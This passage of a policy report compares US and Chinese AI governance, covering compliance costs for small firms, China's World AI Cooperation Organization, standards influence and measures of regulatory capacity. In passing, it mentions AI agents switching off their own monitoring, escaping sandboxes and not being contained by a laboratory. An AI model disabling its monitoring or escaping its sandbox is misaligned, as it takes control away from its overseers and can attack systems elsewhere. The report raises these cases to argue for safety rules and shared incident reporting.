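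Regulation could also help innovation by making people more willing to use AI. Sheehan expects rules that verify companies' claims to increase public confidence and adoption. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. But the survey does not show that regulation caused this optimism, which has not clearly led to greater use. CSIS reports a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. A McKinsey survey earlier that year found almost no difference in AI use between companies in the two regions.

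### Small companies and fixed costs

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it is a heavier burden for small companies. Suppose a developer needs 20 employees, at $400,000 each per year, to write safety frameworks, prepare reports and deal with auditors. That $8 million a year would be 1.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.02% for one that earns $40 billion. A startup with $5 million in revenue could not afford it. Large companies might welcome such rules because the rules keep out competitors.

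Losing small companies could slow innovation more than their size suggests. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before it shook the American stock market in January 2025. If regulation had stopped DeepSeek from starting, the loss would have been large, but no count of delayed models would have included it.

The American state laws largely avoid this problem through their thresholds. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which the laws begin to apply. As chips improve, more startups will exceed that threshold, but the revenue threshold will still exempt them from the most expensive duties. The objection is stronger against China's rules, because even a small company has to file if it offers its own model to the public.

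Small companies can still suffer when governments restrict the models they depend on, as the legal startup Legion said it did when Fable 5 went offline. A ban on Chinese models, which El Financiero describes as a possibility, could affect many more. Polsia, a startup in San Francisco, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem. After a ban, Polsia could look for a cheap American model, but it would have to rebuild part of its product and might pay more.

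## Is governing AI a race of its own?

If clear rules make people more willing to use AI, governing it well could be an advantage as well as a burden. Several writers went further in 2025 and 2026 and called AI governance a race. They use the word to make three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | How it is supposed to work | What would count as winning |
|---|---|---|
| Good governance earns trust | People and companies use more AI when they trust the safeguards | Wider use that follows from better safeguards |
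| Early rule-writers shape foreign rules | Other countries copy rules that already suit the writer's companies | Foreign laws and standards based on one's own |
| Skilled regulators let companies move faster | Officials find real dangers quickly and let harmless products through | Shorter reviews without more serious incidents |

### Earning trust

On 2 July 2025, the day after the Senate stripped the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, Yang argued in the magazine National Interest that success in AI depends on "who can earn global adoption" and not only on who builds the fastest model. In his view, adoption requires trust, which is earned through transparency, accountability and good governance, so the United States should set national safety and privacy standards that leave room for research.

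The evidence for Yang's argument is thin. Chinese optimism about AI has not clearly led to wider use, and Chinese open-weight models have spread around the world even though their developers publish few safety tests. Many users seem to care more about price and the freedom to modify a model than about safety tests. Trust probably matters more to hospitals and banks, because their mistakes can ruin people. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, may offer a better test. If hospitals and banks that had avoided AI began to buy it from audited developers, the argument would gain some support.

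A country can benefit from greater trust in AI without outdoing another country. If American hospitals came to trust AI more, Chinese hospitals would be no worse off. American and Chinese companies compete on trust only where they want the same customers.

### Writing the rules for other countries

Most people who describe a governance race mean competition to influence other countries' rules. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) wrote in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* that China had "surged ahead" in this race, and they worry that Beijing's agenda could weaken free speech abroad. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sees an intensifying race over both standards and development.

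Wong and Fedasiuk give the most detailed warning. They describe three ways in which Chinese rules could spread:

- China can propose standards in international bodies. Its government reported in 2025 that it had filed 505 proposals with the two main ones, ISO and IEC, many of them about AI and the internet.
- It can make agreements with other governments. In September 2025 China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to launch an AI safety network and to write a joint plan for AI adoption modelled on China's.
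- It can export rules together with equipment. A ministry that buys cheap Chinese data centres and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to adopt Chinese-style regulation too. Wong and Fedasiuk consider this the most important of the three.

If a country adopted China's rules on training data, registration and labelling, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a separate version, leave the market or censor its answers. Wong and Fedasiuk see an early version of this problem in the European Union, where Apple delayed live translation and other features, citing the Digital Markets Act.

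China's AI rules could spread to other countries, but people who make this argument name no country that has copied its filing test. Their best examples are joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for use in Southeast Asia. They also count more than $22 billion of Chinese digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, but that averages only about $210 million per country and includes telecoms networks and surveillance systems. The comparison with Europe's influence is also limited, because a small country that imposed costly rules would have much less power to make foreign companies comply.

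Chinese models can carry political limits abroad without any change in foreign law. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the army's crushing of the Tiananmen Square protests on 4 June 1989. Even when researchers run the models on their own machines and remove the basic filters, the answers reflect the political content of the training data.

The number of proposals China files shows effort more than influence. AEI, the American think tank where Wong and Fedasiuk are fellows, reports that by 2021 China held more than 30% of leadership positions in technical work at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. AEI attributes this partly to Western companies sending fewer people to standards meetings after cutting their travel budgets in the 2008 recession. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) was more sceptical of the popular story that China is taking over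 standards bodies, granting only that parts of it "ring true". An enforced foreign law requiring a Chinese-style safety assessment would be much better evidence of influence than more proposals.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious project of this kind is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The Russian news agency RIA Novosti's list of signatories includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the European Union. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam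 and Georgia, signed on 31 July. By November, 38 countries had signed.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the WAICO agreement. WAICO aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks. It covers only civilian AI. The functions he lists include training, matching members' needs with suppliers, coordinating rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development, but none involves inspecting laboratories or punishing members.

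A Council makes WAICO's decisions, by consensus if it can. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories joined, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. Magliveras mentions no veto for China. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with at least a year's notice.

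The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China was the first to ratify it, on 6 November (Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026)). Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian news site Vesti. Another Russian site, Klerk.ru, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. It is unclear whether a third country has ratified. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation was still preparing to operate. Magliveras warns that if WAICO starts with three members and few others join, it could become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

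Some governments have reasons to join the World AI Cooperation Organization that have little to do with choosing between Washington and Beijing. Kazakhstan's government wanted access to good practice and training, and to narrow the technology gap, according to a notice on Mail.ru. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

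### Shanghai, the United Nations and Washington

China held the signing on the eve of its annual World AI Conference, which Xi Jinping opened in person for the first time. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) counts 102 countries and international organisations and more than 400,000 visitors. The main documents were two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine report from the conference, describes Xi praising open-source AI and complaining that some countries had "overstretched" the idea of national security, a criticism of American export controls. Guterres told the audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

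Geopolitical Monitor considers the United Nations central to China's strategy. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. TNW reports that when the Dialogue first met in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. Neither UN body can make binding law. Magliveras thinks this makes WAICO more important, because the UN might find it hard to ignore any rules WAICO had already written.

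China has also found partners outside WAICO for work that is less political. According to Fudan University's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, one of the university's centres helped prepare a network for AI training with members in 19 countries. Institutions from Germany, India and Saudi Arabia signed the network's cooperation framework in Geneva.

The US government does not appear to have responded officially to WAICO, but its general position is clear. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025) counted 20 mentions of America in his speech and one of collaboration. After Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with Chinese researchers in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for inviting foreigners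 to "tell the United States how to regulate AI".

Some observers think China is filling a gap that Washington left. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* quotes an American scholar of AI policy at the Shanghai conference as saying, "We've completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China." The article adds that China's own rules still deal inadequately with frontier risks, so the gap it is filling is mostly in diplomacy, not safety.

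Wong and Fedasiuk blame Beijing more but reach a similar practical conclusion. They want Washington to take part in international bodies and look for common ground with countries such as Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India. That would give smaller countries an alternative to Chinese and European rules. But Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that Americans would first have to agree on what they want other countries to do.

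### Regulators who can move faster

In January 2025 a Chinese vice-premier compared AI to a car, saying that nobody can safely accelerate "if the braking system isn't under control". Skilled regulators can help provide that control because they are less likely to restrict AI too much or too little.

Suppose officials review 20 new models a year, two of which are dangerous. Inexperienced testers might miss one dangerous model and hold back six harmless ones for two months each, causing a total of 12 months of needless delay. Skilled testers might catch both dangerous models and hold back only one harmless model for two months. In this example, skilled testers would protect the public better and delay companies less.

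These numbers are invented, but the Fable 5 case shows how the mechanism could work. Skilled government testers could have quickly checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models had the same abilities, and a reliable answer in the first few days might have shortened the shutdown. Chinese regulators also seem to have become faster with practice. But officials can also speed up reviews by checking less, so shorter waits are evidence of skill only if the reviews still catch dangerous models.

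### Why "race" is a poor description

In a race, competitors pursue the same goal and at least one loses. Competition over technical standards partly fits this description, because a country that requires one label format imposes costs on companies that use another.

Most safety rules do not put countries in a race, because a country with a good rule usually loses nothing when others copy it, and may become safer. If California published an anonymous summary of an incident in which agents had switched off their own monitoring, Chinese laboratories could look for the same fault. A Chinese rule that kept agents inside their sandboxes would also protect American hospitals, since an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere.

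The ChinaFile contributor who welcomed a governance race had this kind of borrowing in mind. The remark concerned three draft AI laws by Chinese legal scholars:

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft would penalise a company that retaliated against a whistleblower by at least twelve months' wages. It would also require companies that provide AI agents to let users withdraw an agent's authority and shut it down.
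- Nanjing University's draft would divide liability for harm among developers, providers, deployers and users, according to their fault, control and contribution.
- The China University of Political Science and Law's draft would hold the providers of foundation models liable if they knew or should have known of misuse, with exemptions for open-source models.

None of these drafts is law, but a 2019 draft by scholars somewhat resembles the data protection law China adopted in 2021. American legislators could borrow the whistleblower penalty without waiting for China to enact it.

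Wu (2025) finds that the two countries are partly converging on a fragmented approach, with local governments and the technology industry playing large roles in both. His phrase "regulatory arms race" fits these findings poorly.

A race for reputation rewards governments for making announcements. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may be "more performative than substantive" but expect it to bring diplomatic benefits anyway. If they are right, a government can gain from launching an organisation or an action plan long before it has enough skilled staff to carry out its promises. Competition could still improve rules and leave both countries better prepared if it centred on the unglamorous programmes on laboratories, safety assessments and datasets that Wong and Fedasiuk think will matter most in ten years.

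Viewing AI governance as a race more clearly harms cooperation. An official who sees every foreign proposal as a bid for influence has a reason to reject even a good one. Bessent's attack on the Sanders panel shows that listening to Chinese experts can draw political attacks, although he announced plans for talks with Beijing himself a few weeks later. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* reports that more than a dozen informal channels between Western and Chinese experts have kept discussion of AI risks going since about 2023, even when official diplomacy broke down.

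### Signs of governance capacity

It would be easier to tell useful rules from symbolic ones if governments published evidence of their governance capacity, meaning their ability to understand AI systems, set workable rules, and detect and correct failures. Four signs would be especially informative:

| Sign | What to measure | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Officials who can test a frontier model themselves, and their budget | The American testing centre has about $15 million a year; China has no specialised central body to compare it with |
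| Time to correction | Days from the start of an incident to its discovery, report and repair | A few American cases, but hardly any public Chinese ones |
| Independent access | Share of frontier models that outsiders test before release, and what they may see | CAISI had completed more than 40 voluntary assessments by May 2026; CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register models |
| Enforcement | Orders and penalties by type of violation, and whether the problem returned | China acted against more than 14,000 products in one phase of a campaign; California has sued OpenAI under older laws |

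These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two countries. Chinese authorities have acted in far more cases, but many concerned illegal content or missing registrations. One successful lawsuit against a laboratory for failing to contain its AI agents could improve frontier safety more than thousands of such actions.

How quickly a government or company responds to incidents is a more useful measure than how many it reports, especially if each stage of the response is dated. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell how much of the apparent three-month delay before the public heard of OpenAI's alleged intrusion in Australia came from failing to notice it and how much from failing to disclose it. Response time still leaves out incidents that nobody discovers.

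Fudan University released a Global AI Governance Index at the Shanghai conference, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. Its researchers evaluate governance from the perspective of developing countries, and a university vice president said the reports released at the conference would present the positions of China and the Global South. That perspective is legitimate but does not replace neutral figures on staff, access and response times. There do not yet appear to be comparable figures for the United States and China on all four signs.

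Staff numbers and budgets would be the easiest to collect, because governments can publish them without revealing any company's secrets. The UN's scientific panel could ask every country for them in the same format. The United States and China could also record when each learns of an incident and when it warns the other through their planned channel, so that their response times could be compared.
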